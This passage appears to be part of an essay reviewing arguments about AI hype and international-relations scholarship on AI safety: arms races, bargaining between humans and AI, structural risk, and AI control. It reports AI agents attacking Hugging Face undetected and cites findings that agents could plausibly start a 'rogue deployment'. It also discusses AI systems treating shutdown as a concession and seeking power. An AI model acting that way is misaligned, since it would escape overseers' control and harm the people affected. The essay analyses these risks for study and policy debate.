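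The experts thus exaggerated a spectacular danger and overlooked a less dramatic one. The oversight is as good a reason to worry about dangers that a field isn't studying as the exaggeration is to doubt warnings about new technology. Anyone who remembers only the exaggeration will conclude that such warnings are usually wrong.

Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen conclude that the forces most likely to bring about geopolitical change through AI are "sociological and institutional, not technological". The United States, for instance, treats cyberspace as a military domain, like land or sea, largely because certain Air Force and intelligence officials held particular ideas about information technology in the 1990s and 2000s. Other officials might have organised cyber defence differently around the same computers. With AI, too, it is unclear whose ideas will prevail, and the three think that scholars who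 reason only from the technology's features end up telling stories in which everything gets "bigger, faster, smarter, better". They still accept that AI may transform world affairs.

Baele and Bukhari suggest that the military build-up around AI may be a case of securitisation, so an exaggerated threat could help leaders escape democratic checks.

But scepticism has a mixed record as well. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022), which Bode cites, argues that air warfare remains a contest between hiding and finding. It appeared within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where cheap drones have since changed how soldiers move, hide and die. Drones haven't given either side a quick victory, so the article was right about decisive results but looks too cautious about the fighting itself. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) recalls a worse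 mistake, the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". The United States was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology when he made it. Panetta and Krugman were both talking about the internet, so readers can cite whichever precedent suits their view of AI.

The argument about institutions is also limited, because it works best for a technology that does roughly what its owners want. In that case, the owners' plans and rivalries explain most of what happens. The argument explains less about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody at the company had planned. A sociologist could still ask why the company's monitoring missed the attack for as long as it did, and who decided how much monitoring was enough.

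Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI* (2024), thinks the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a subtler change that has already begun. Sticher argues that decision-makers will eventually have better information about what their adversaries are doing and intend to do, whereas most writers stress AI's role in spreading disinformation. Since uncertainty shapes so much of how states interact, this would change the international system even if AI were never decisive in battle.

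Fearon's theory of war gives the idea some support. If states fight partly because they misjudge each other's strength and resolve, better information should prevent some wars, but not all, because a state may still attack a rival that is about to overtake it. Rivals will also use AI to deceive each other, so the benefit depends on analysts improving faster than forgers. And even a state that knew exactly what a rival's leaders wanted would not know what their AI agents might do without permission. IR scholars have hardly begun to study this kind of uncertainty.

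### Abilities and progress up to late 2026

The idea that language models only imitate understanding is now hard to defend as an account of what they can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, mentions the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as one sign that AI is speeding up research. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Philosophers can still debate whether a machine that solves such a problem understands it, but a general planning against that machine will care more about what it can do.

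AI agents' abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Someone who saw only one of these two kinds of task might think that AI could already replace the researchers, or that the agents were nearly useless.

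Users' impressions are also a poor guide. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, and many programmers are now reluctant to work without them, which makes the trial hard to repeat. The trial is still a good reason to check specific claims about a product, especially one that an army is about to buy, but it doesn't support a general belief that AI can do little.

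The best evidence on progress comes from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, including about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. It concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

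**How much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025**

| Method | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

*Figures from METR, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).*

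All of these figures are above 1, so the pace rose on every analysis. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the rise, and guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

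Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds a similar pattern across the industry. Progress has sped up since 2023 on three of Epoch's four measures of capability, rather than hitting the wall Marcus described. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

Measurement is the weak point. METR's figures come from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are reaching the ceiling of many of the benchmarks. Another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. People tend to drop qualifications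 like these when they repeat the claims. For example, AP (2026) says in the summary line of a story that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but doesn't mention there that the figure applies only to well-specified tasks.

None of this shows that superintelligence is near, and AI researchers have a poor record of setting dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These figures also don't refute LeCun's argument, because they measure only how fast language models are improving, and his argument is about how far they can go. But his argument may matter less than it once did, because if language models can do a large share of AI research, they can help to find whatever design replaces them.

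### Slow adoption in the wider economy

The critics who expect slow effects have the best evidence. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of data centre construction so far. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without this spending. Including the stock market boom raises the effect to about 0.6%.

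These figures measure spending on AI and the wealth of people who own shares in it, not whether AI makes anyone's work more productive. Furman, an economist, believes it has begun to do so, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation.

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, reach a similar view. They find that adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, probably for reasons that predate generative AI. AI's effects on jobs look small, apart from some on young workers and a few narrow occupations.

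Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly claim that events have supported them so far. That may change, since Carollo and colleagues themselves expect large and lasting productivity gains later on. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gave a reason to expect a sudden change. He thought companies would be slow to build today's awkward models into their work, and that a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a firm much as a new employee does, might arrive before they had finished. Years of small effects could then end in a jump. Figures from the slow years fit both this theory and the theory that adoption will stay slow, so they can't show which is right.

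National averages also don't show where adoption is fastest. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports daily bills of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. Low AI use at an insurance company reduces the national average but doesn't affect how quickly OpenAI builds its next model.

### Who gains from fear

It is reasonable to suspect companies that warn about their own products. Their warnings can impress investors and lead to licensing rules that only rich firms can afford. They can also draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions, for which a company might have to pay now. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

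In *Talking existential risk into being* (2024), Salla Westerstrand, Rauli Westerstrand and Jani Koskinen judge the argument that AI could cause human extinction by three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether the claim is true, whether the people who make it are sincere, and whether it is morally right. They find fault on all three counts and warn that the argument steers AI development towards the economic interests of a few.

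Securitisation theory describes how talk can turn a danger into a political priority. Talk alone cannot make the danger real or unreal, and an asteroid will hit or miss whatever anyone says about it. AI differs from an asteroid in that talk about its power can encourage people to build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The warnings may therefore have helped to create what they warned about, but that is no reason to think them false.

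Many people who issue such warnings have little to gain from public fear of a product. Bengio and Russell are university professors who don't sell AI models. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand. More recently, Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Professors and former employees may still want attention, grants or book sales, but Ng's theory about crushing open-source competitors can't explain their warnings.

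The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the theory well either. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, and it may have hoped those would be weaker, but a firm that wanted fear to produce regulation would probably have welcomed the bill.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged the industry to slow down that month. A cynic could answer that a pause would benefit whichever company is ahead.

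The cynic would have more trouble explaining the report that Anthropic published in August, because a company trying to frighten people would have rounded up its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

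Anthropic had a possible motive for sounding calmer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Fear may help a company raise money, but reassurance may help it avoid restrictions, so knowing that a company has interests does not show whether it will exaggerate or understate the risks.

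### What a motive can and cannot show

A speaker's motive affects how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real and then hears a warning about it. How much they should change their estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give that warning if the danger were real, compared with if it were not.

**How much a warning should change an estimate of 10%**

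| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that profits from fear | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| A company that fears regulation | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| An employee who gives up a job to speak | 20% | 4% | 36% |

*Invented figures.*

At worst, then, a selfish motive makes a warning uninformative and leaves the estimate at 10%. A warning would lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to give one when there was no danger. The employee's row also overstates the evidence if it describes one person among thousands. Some people in any large company will hold extreme views and leave over them, so we should expect a few resignations even if the danger is imaginary. The reasons these people give are therefore better evidence than the number who resign.

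The same rule applies to the sceptics. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replied to the 2023 statement by arguing that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely and should not be a global priority. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which would profit if people stopped worrying about AI. Google's interest doesn't refute the essay's arguments, some of which are good.

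Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people to mine metals, run power stations and make chips. A superintelligence would presumably know this and want to keep humanity alive. It could manage without people only once the whole economy was automated, and each step towards that point would give people a chance to intervene. Richards and colleagues also doubt that AI researchers believe their own warnings. They suggest that anyone who did would want to stop all AI research immediately, yet most researchers carry on.

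Robots have advanced more slowly than software, so AI's physical dependence on people counts against forecasts of sudden extinction. It is less reassuring about control, because an AI that depended on people could keep them alive without leaving them in charge, as farmers do with cattle. Checkpoints also help only if people notice that they have reached one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. A minimal rogue deployment is far from a takeover, but people would have to detect events like it for a checkpoint to work.

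Researchers who keep building AI may still believe that it is very dangerous, because they may be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a problem familiar to IR scholars. Each may hope to build it more carefully than a competitor would. That may be bad reasoning or self-deception, but the critics' argument fails because such behaviour doesn't prove that researchers doubt the danger.

### What the single word let writers skip

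The record to late 2026 supports the critics who said that AI would spread slowly through the economy. It is strong evidence against the critics who said that AI could do little or had stopped improving. Companies do have reasons to exaggerate, but that is only a reason to discount their claims, and the argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't rest on those claims.

Calling all of these claims hype makes it easy to mistake evidence against one for evidence against another. If most firms barely use AI, a forecast of mass unemployment next year is probably wrong. But low adoption has almost no bearing on whether a very capable system inside one company could escape its developers' control, since that would not require other firms to use it. Baele and Bukhari treat "doomsday or utopian" headlines as products of hype. They grant that real concerns lie behind the headlines, but go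 on to discuss war, norms and strategy without examining the doomsday argument. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen observe that "doomsayer warnings" about an arms race are as common as they were in the mid-2010s, but repetition does not make a warning wrong. Their interest in institutions would have been useful for asking how a company might fail to control its own system.

Some safety writers also left out adoption entirely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the winner's AI brings either success or disaster as soon as it exists, without anyone having to install it, pay for it or learn to trust it. That simplification is fair for a system that escapes from a laboratory and acts within days, but poor for what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over too many decisions. That danger would arise through adoption, so surveys of how many firms and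 ministries rely on AI, and for which decisions, are among the best measures of how close it is.

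## Work that joins the two approaches

Some of the earliest work to combine IR with AI safety tried to explain dangers that can arise without anyone intending harm or any machine failing, such as people gradually handing over too many decisions to AI. Later writers have applied theories of war to AI systems, added loss of control to the study of arms races, and proposed new institutions. Some of these borrowed ideas change a conclusion, while others only add vocabulary. One test is whether the author could have reached the same conclusion without the borrowed idea.

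### Structural risk

Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, brought questions about states and power to a community that had mostly treated safety as a technical problem. He divided the subject into the technology's likely development, the politics around it, and the institutions that would govern it well. The dangers he listed included stronger dictatorships, unstable relations between nuclear powers, and a race in which developers sacrifice safety.

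A year later Remco Zwetsloot, also a political scientist, and Dafoe wrote an article for Lawfare about how people classify the risks of AI. Most discussions divided these risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its designers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a third category, "structural" risk, for harm that arises from the incentives and pressures around a technology.

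If a navy builds an AI system that can track submarines, a rival that relies on submarines to deter a nuclear attack may put its other missiles on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more likely. This could happen even if the system works as designed and the navy has no plan to attack anyone, so neither better alignment nor a law against misuse would remove the danger.

Incentives also affect how people build AI. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to identify her. Uber had set automatic emergency braking to stay off whenever the software was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. An engineer would want to fix the software, while someone studying structural risk would also ask whether competition had led Uber to put a smooth ride ahead of caution.

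Almost any accident has causes like these, so the category can become too broad to be useful. It is most useful when it leads to a testable prediction. If competition caused Uber's decision, other companies under the same pressure should make similar choices, and replacing one team of engineers will not solve the problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea does change a conclusion, because it implies that aligned AI in the hands of well-meaning people could still lead to disaster.

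### Bargaining between humans and AI

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's theory of war to a conflict between humans and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He sees a gap in the usual argument about misaligned AI. Even if AI systems compete with humans for the same things, the two sides need not fight, because most conflicts between states never become wars.

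In Fearon's model, two sides divide a prize, and war destroys part of it. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 40% of the prize from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gave each more than that. Rational opponents should therefore fight only if they disagree about their chances or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

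Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly as much power as humans. He leaves out far stronger systems because bargaining would not matter to them, just as people do not bargain with ants. His argument therefore covers an earlier stage than Bostrom's account of superintelligence. The AI side could be one system, a swarm of copies or a loose group that fights like guerrillas, and it would not need a government.

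Goldstein thinks humans and AI would probably disagree about their odds of winning. If both sides believed they had an 80% chance of winning the war described above, each would expect 0.64 from fighting, and no division could give both of them that much. Governments can study a rival army's past wars, but humans and AI have never fought one, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of its military strength. People who think AI can only be an obedient tool might put their own chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

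War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds, if one side is growing stronger. In a simple example with invented numbers, humans and AI systems divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and a war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. Humans have a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second, because AI keeps improving.

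If humans fight now, they can expect a total of 1.3, which is 70% of two prizes minus the cost of war. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the AI systems can take nearly everything, since humans could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to humans, so they do better by attacking.

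Yet both sides would prefer a deal to war. If humans took the whole prize now and the AI systems left them 0.4 later, humans would get 1.4 and the AI systems 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. But nobody could make the AI systems leave humans that 0.4 once they were stronger.

**When humans do better by fighting now (own calculations)**

| Humans' chance of winning later | Value to humans of war now | Most that peace can give them | Better choice |
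|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.3 | No difference |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |

Somewhat higher losses from war would not prevent this. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.2, attacking would be worth 1.2 to humans and peace only 1.0, because the threat to fight later would also be weaker. Peace would become the better choice only if each side's loss exceeded 0.4.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI systems have improved steadily as developers have used more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. Fearon has argued that rivals can often adjust their bargains as power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are the most dangerous.

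Some bargains would themselves shift power. When two armies want the same hill, for example, whichever gets it will be better placed to take the rest of the territory. Alignment researchers usually treat an off switch as a feature engineers should build into an AI system. Goldstein also considers it a concession by the system, because accepting one would weaken the system in every later dispute. A right to improve itself would strengthen the system instead.

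The example depends on the AI systems taking all they can in the second period. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* challenges that step with an economic model in which a greedy superintelligence often takes less than it could. A superintelligence that expects to live off human output has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing, much as a king who plans to tax the same farmers every year leaves them their seed. People who can move to a rival system's territory may get even better terms. In the example, humans would have no reason to attack if they could count on getting more than 0.3 later. But the AI has this reason for restraint only as long as people produce something it cannot make more cheaply without them.

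Trade could also help. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans. If trade increased the first period's prize to 1.3 and humans kept all of it, peace would be worth 1.4 to them even if their chance of winning later were only 20%. But AI systems that own property might grow stronger faster.

Several of Goldstein's other remedies have similar drawbacks. If AI systems reasoned as humans do, the two sides would be more likely to agree about the odds, but he also wants AI systems to think in many different ways, which would make it harder for them to unite. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. This draws on Schelling's observation that enemies can limit a war without a formal agreement if both recognise an obvious line, such as an island's shore. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could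 spare in return for AI systems sparing theirs, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. A territory would create a border that both sides could recognise, but it would also give the AI systems a base. Capping AI's progress would deal with the shift in power more directly, if competing governments could agree to it.

The model assumes that the AI side has fairly stable goals, can forecast a war and can decide collectively whether to accept an offer. But AI companies replace their systems every few months, and a new system might not honour a bargain that an older one made. The model also assumes that each side will accept part of what it wants, but an AI system whose main goal was to avoid ever being switched off could not compromise on it. Humanity is not a single actor either, so a government that relied on an AI system might protect it from other governments that wanted it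 destroyed.

Even so, Goldstein changes the argument about misaligned AI, in which the size of the danger had seemed to depend mostly on what AI systems want and can do. Under Fearon's theory, it also depends on how suddenly they gain power and whether either side can make a promise that the other believes.

### A race that everyone could lose

Rendall and colleagues study states but see a similar problem between humans and AI. Humans might fear that an AI system was about to gain the upper hand, and the system might expect them to shut it down. Either could then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

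Their main argument is that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, or helping build a machine that nobody can control. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is why they object to their field's focus on narrow AI, which is unlikely to take control from humans. If anarchy among states gave way to hierarchy, a superintelligence rather than a state could end up at the top.

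They describe several ways in which a race could lead to war. Because spies cannot count AI capability as they can missiles, two rivals might both expect to win. A government might enter a crisis unaware that a cyberattack had already damaged its forces. A weaker state that was falling further behind might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. One precedent is the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could help launch missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

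Loss of control differs from the other two dangers because rivals have a common interest in preventing it. Rendall and colleagues therefore want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem even if they agree on nothing else. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

Sharing safety methods would also reduce the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least careful actor decides what happens to everyone. If each of ten developers had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%. If one country published a good safety method, it could lower the risk from all ten.

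The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, while some alignment methods also make AI more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, which helped turn those models into popular products. A government might fear that sharing such a method would help its rival catch up. It should be more willing to share methods that mainly reveal danger, such as tests for deception.

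Rendall and colleagues' parallel with neorealism adds less. Besides the argument from instrumental convergence, they suggest that competition could favour power-seeking even if few systems began by wanting power. Governments will want AI that increases their influence, and systems that do not put power first may lose ground to those that do. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, made a similar argument about states. He thought states that ignored competitive pressures would suffer for it, so the survivors would come to resemble each other.

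This argument from competition avoids Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence, because it does not depend on how an AI system reasons about its goals. But competition seldom eliminates states. Few have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and many weak ones survive. Companies often withdraw old AI models, so selection may be stronger among AI systems than among states. Whether this selection favours power-seeking depends on what buyers want, and an army may prefer a system that obeys. So far, Rendall and colleagues have mostly borrowed vocabulary from international relations, since their conclusions do not depend on the comparison with states. Their argument about loss of control does change the usual view of an arms race, because it implies that each side has a reason to help the other with safety.

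They say less about how the three dangers affect each other. A government might bomb a rival's data centre because it expects the rival to lose control of its AI rather than to win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction includes both motives.

### Superintelligence as a problem of restraining power

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh treat the control of superintelligence as a problem for republican government. In a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, they write that superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to "gods and God". Their 2024 essay, *Bounding Superpowers*, extends the theory in Deudney's book *Bounding Power*. In a review also titled *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) groups Deudney with Michael Doyle as scholars who find new ideas about world politics in older political thought.

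Republican political theorists propose dividing power among several bodies that restrain one another, to guard against both anarchy and tyranny. A constitution of this kind is meant to keep people safe even if a ruler has bad goals. Applying the same approach to AI means protecting people from a system whose goals may be bad, whereas alignment researchers mostly try to give it good ones. Some AI safety researchers already do this in research on "AI control". They assume that a model may be misaligned, limit what it can access and use other models to monitor it.

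Constitutional limits could also restrain the owners of a superintelligence. If several independent bodies had to approve any major use of the system, a faction could not easily use it to seize power.

James Madison, a leading drafter of the US Constitution, expected officials to check each other because each would want to protect the power of their own office. AI systems may not have such rivalries, especially if they are copies of the same model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so a second AI system will not always be an independent check on the first. Using AI systems with different designs, which Goldstein recommends for a different reason, might help.

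A superintelligence might also outwit any institution that tried to restrain it. Constitutions work among people of roughly similar ability, where no official can outthink all the others combined. Republicans in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries faced a milder version of this problem with standing armies, which could overpower the legislatures that paid for them. Many concluded that a free country should not keep a standing army in peacetime. The equivalent for AI would be to refuse to build a system that its overseers could not restrain.

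### An AI cartel

The volume by Kreps and colleagues collects papers on the race to AGI by specialists in AI, IR and national security. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, and RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative commissioned the papers. The editors say they wanted to inform policymakers and strengthen ties "across intellectual communities". They edited the papers only lightly, so the contributors disagree openly, but most of the comparison between them is in the editors' introduction.

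Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the volume's most detailed proposal for a new institution. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because inspectors could not check it without seeing a country's secrets. Nuclear power stations are easier to inspect, since a visit reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

They therefore propose controls on how states put AI into weapons, so that military systems remain easy to tell apart from civilian ones. Rivals could then see what each other was building and would have less reason to suspect a hidden programme. Policy has separated similar technologies before. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos but still launched space rockets from above ground, so observers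 could easily distinguish them.

A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel", would set the rules. Its members might have to put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special hardware, keep it on separate networks and make its decisions easier to understand. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to follow the same rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

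Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms, for example, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of markets. AI companies may similarly want access to military customers. The cartel might also protect its members from new competitors, a danger Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge for some forms of AI governance.

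A watermark can show that a system is military, but a government with a secret weapon would leave the mark off, so a missing mark does not show that a system is civilian. Vaynman and Volpe propose audits, but auditors searching for unmarked systems would need the same intrusive access that created the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel could work only if secret leads were short and cheating brought limited benefits, so that getting to AGI first would not let a state eliminate its rivals. Aschenbrenner, Bostrom and others fear a situation in which these conditions would fail.

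The proposal does not address loss of control, and its rules could miss the most dangerous systems. It would require military AI to be easier to understand while leaving civilian AI opaque. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a private company, and the first uncontrollable system might also come from one. Alignment researchers would want the strictest rules for the most capable systems, whoever owned them. The cartel proposal is a serious contribution to arms control, but it treats AGI as another technology with civilian and military uses, and its argument would change little if the chapter never mentioned AGI.

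### Rideout and the off switch

In nuclear strategy, a country that can "ride out" an attack would still have enough weapons afterwards to retaliate, so its leaders can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their "Rideout" strategy. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster however the AI race develops and to keep as many options open as possible for leaders in a world with advanced AI, rather than to win the race or slow it.

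The United States could adopt much of this strategy without knowing when AGI will arrive or trusting China to keep an agreement. But Rideout conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which works only if each side can sabotage the other's projects. If both superpowers protected their AI industries well enough, neither could stop the other from building a system that threatened everyone.

The nuclear comparison also fails in one important respect. A missile that survives an attack is still under its owner's control, but an AI system that survives every attempt to disable it might not be. Spare data centres and backup power could help a misaligned system keep running. Designers would need to protect the AI industry from outsiders while making sure its owners could still shut it down, and an attacker might try to use any shutdown mechanism they build.

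*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from another RAND project, reports on exercises about a "robot insurgency", a crisis in which AI is the enemy. The participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before a crisis began. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience, but the two recommendations could conflict, because officials fighting a rogue AI system should keep power stations and hospitals working while stopping the data centres that run the system.

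### Whether shared funding helps

The RAND initiative that helped commission the volume receives money from several donors with ties to effective altruism. They include the AI safety funders mentioned earlier, as well as Founders Pledge and Longview, which advise wealthy people on where to give. Some of the scholars nevertheless do not share these donors' fears. Fearon doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, and Kreps wants to reach AGI faster. Michael Horowitz, one of the volume's editors, also co-wrote "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" for *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, the same month the volume appeared.

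Funding may have influenced the questions more than the answers. The contributors were asked how a race to AGI would affect international security and stability, and the editors say "stability" generally means the absence of conflict between states. That wording led IR scholars back to their usual subject. Brundage discusses loss of control, but the chapter on governance does not.

A conference at Perry World House in October 2025 offers a rough comparison, because the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has long supported research on international security, partly funded it. Henry and Shattuck, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, report that participants found the "AGI race" ill-defined. Experts on the AGI panel advised governments to fit AGI into existing strategic frameworks instead of inventing new theories. The report suggests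 that excitement about AGI may give way to "politics and warfare as usual".

So the same institution produced sceptical work with money from different sources. The comparison is weak, because Natalia Henry worked on both projects and six of the report's 22 footnotes cite the earlier volume. But it suggests that the host's choice of participants and questions may matter more than who funds the work. In a small survey before the conference, participants split evenly on whether international talks on the safety of non-military AI should include military AI.

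The small number of people doing this work may be a greater danger than donors dictating its conclusions. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn polarised arguments about AGI into practical strategies. Joel Predd also co-edited the 2025 volume and co-wrote the report on the robot insurgency. Karl Mueller contributed to the volume and helped develop Rideout. At least one of them worked on each of these four RAND publications. A small group can build on its own work quickly, but its members are likely to overlook the same things. RAND also does much of its research for the US government, so its authors often ask what Washington should do.

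Goldstein published outside this programme, as did Rendall and colleagues, and both papers do more than the cartel or Rideout to change how one field sees the other's problem. Donors who want more such work could let political scientists and alignment researchers choose a question together, and pay for a joint paper instead of separate chapters.
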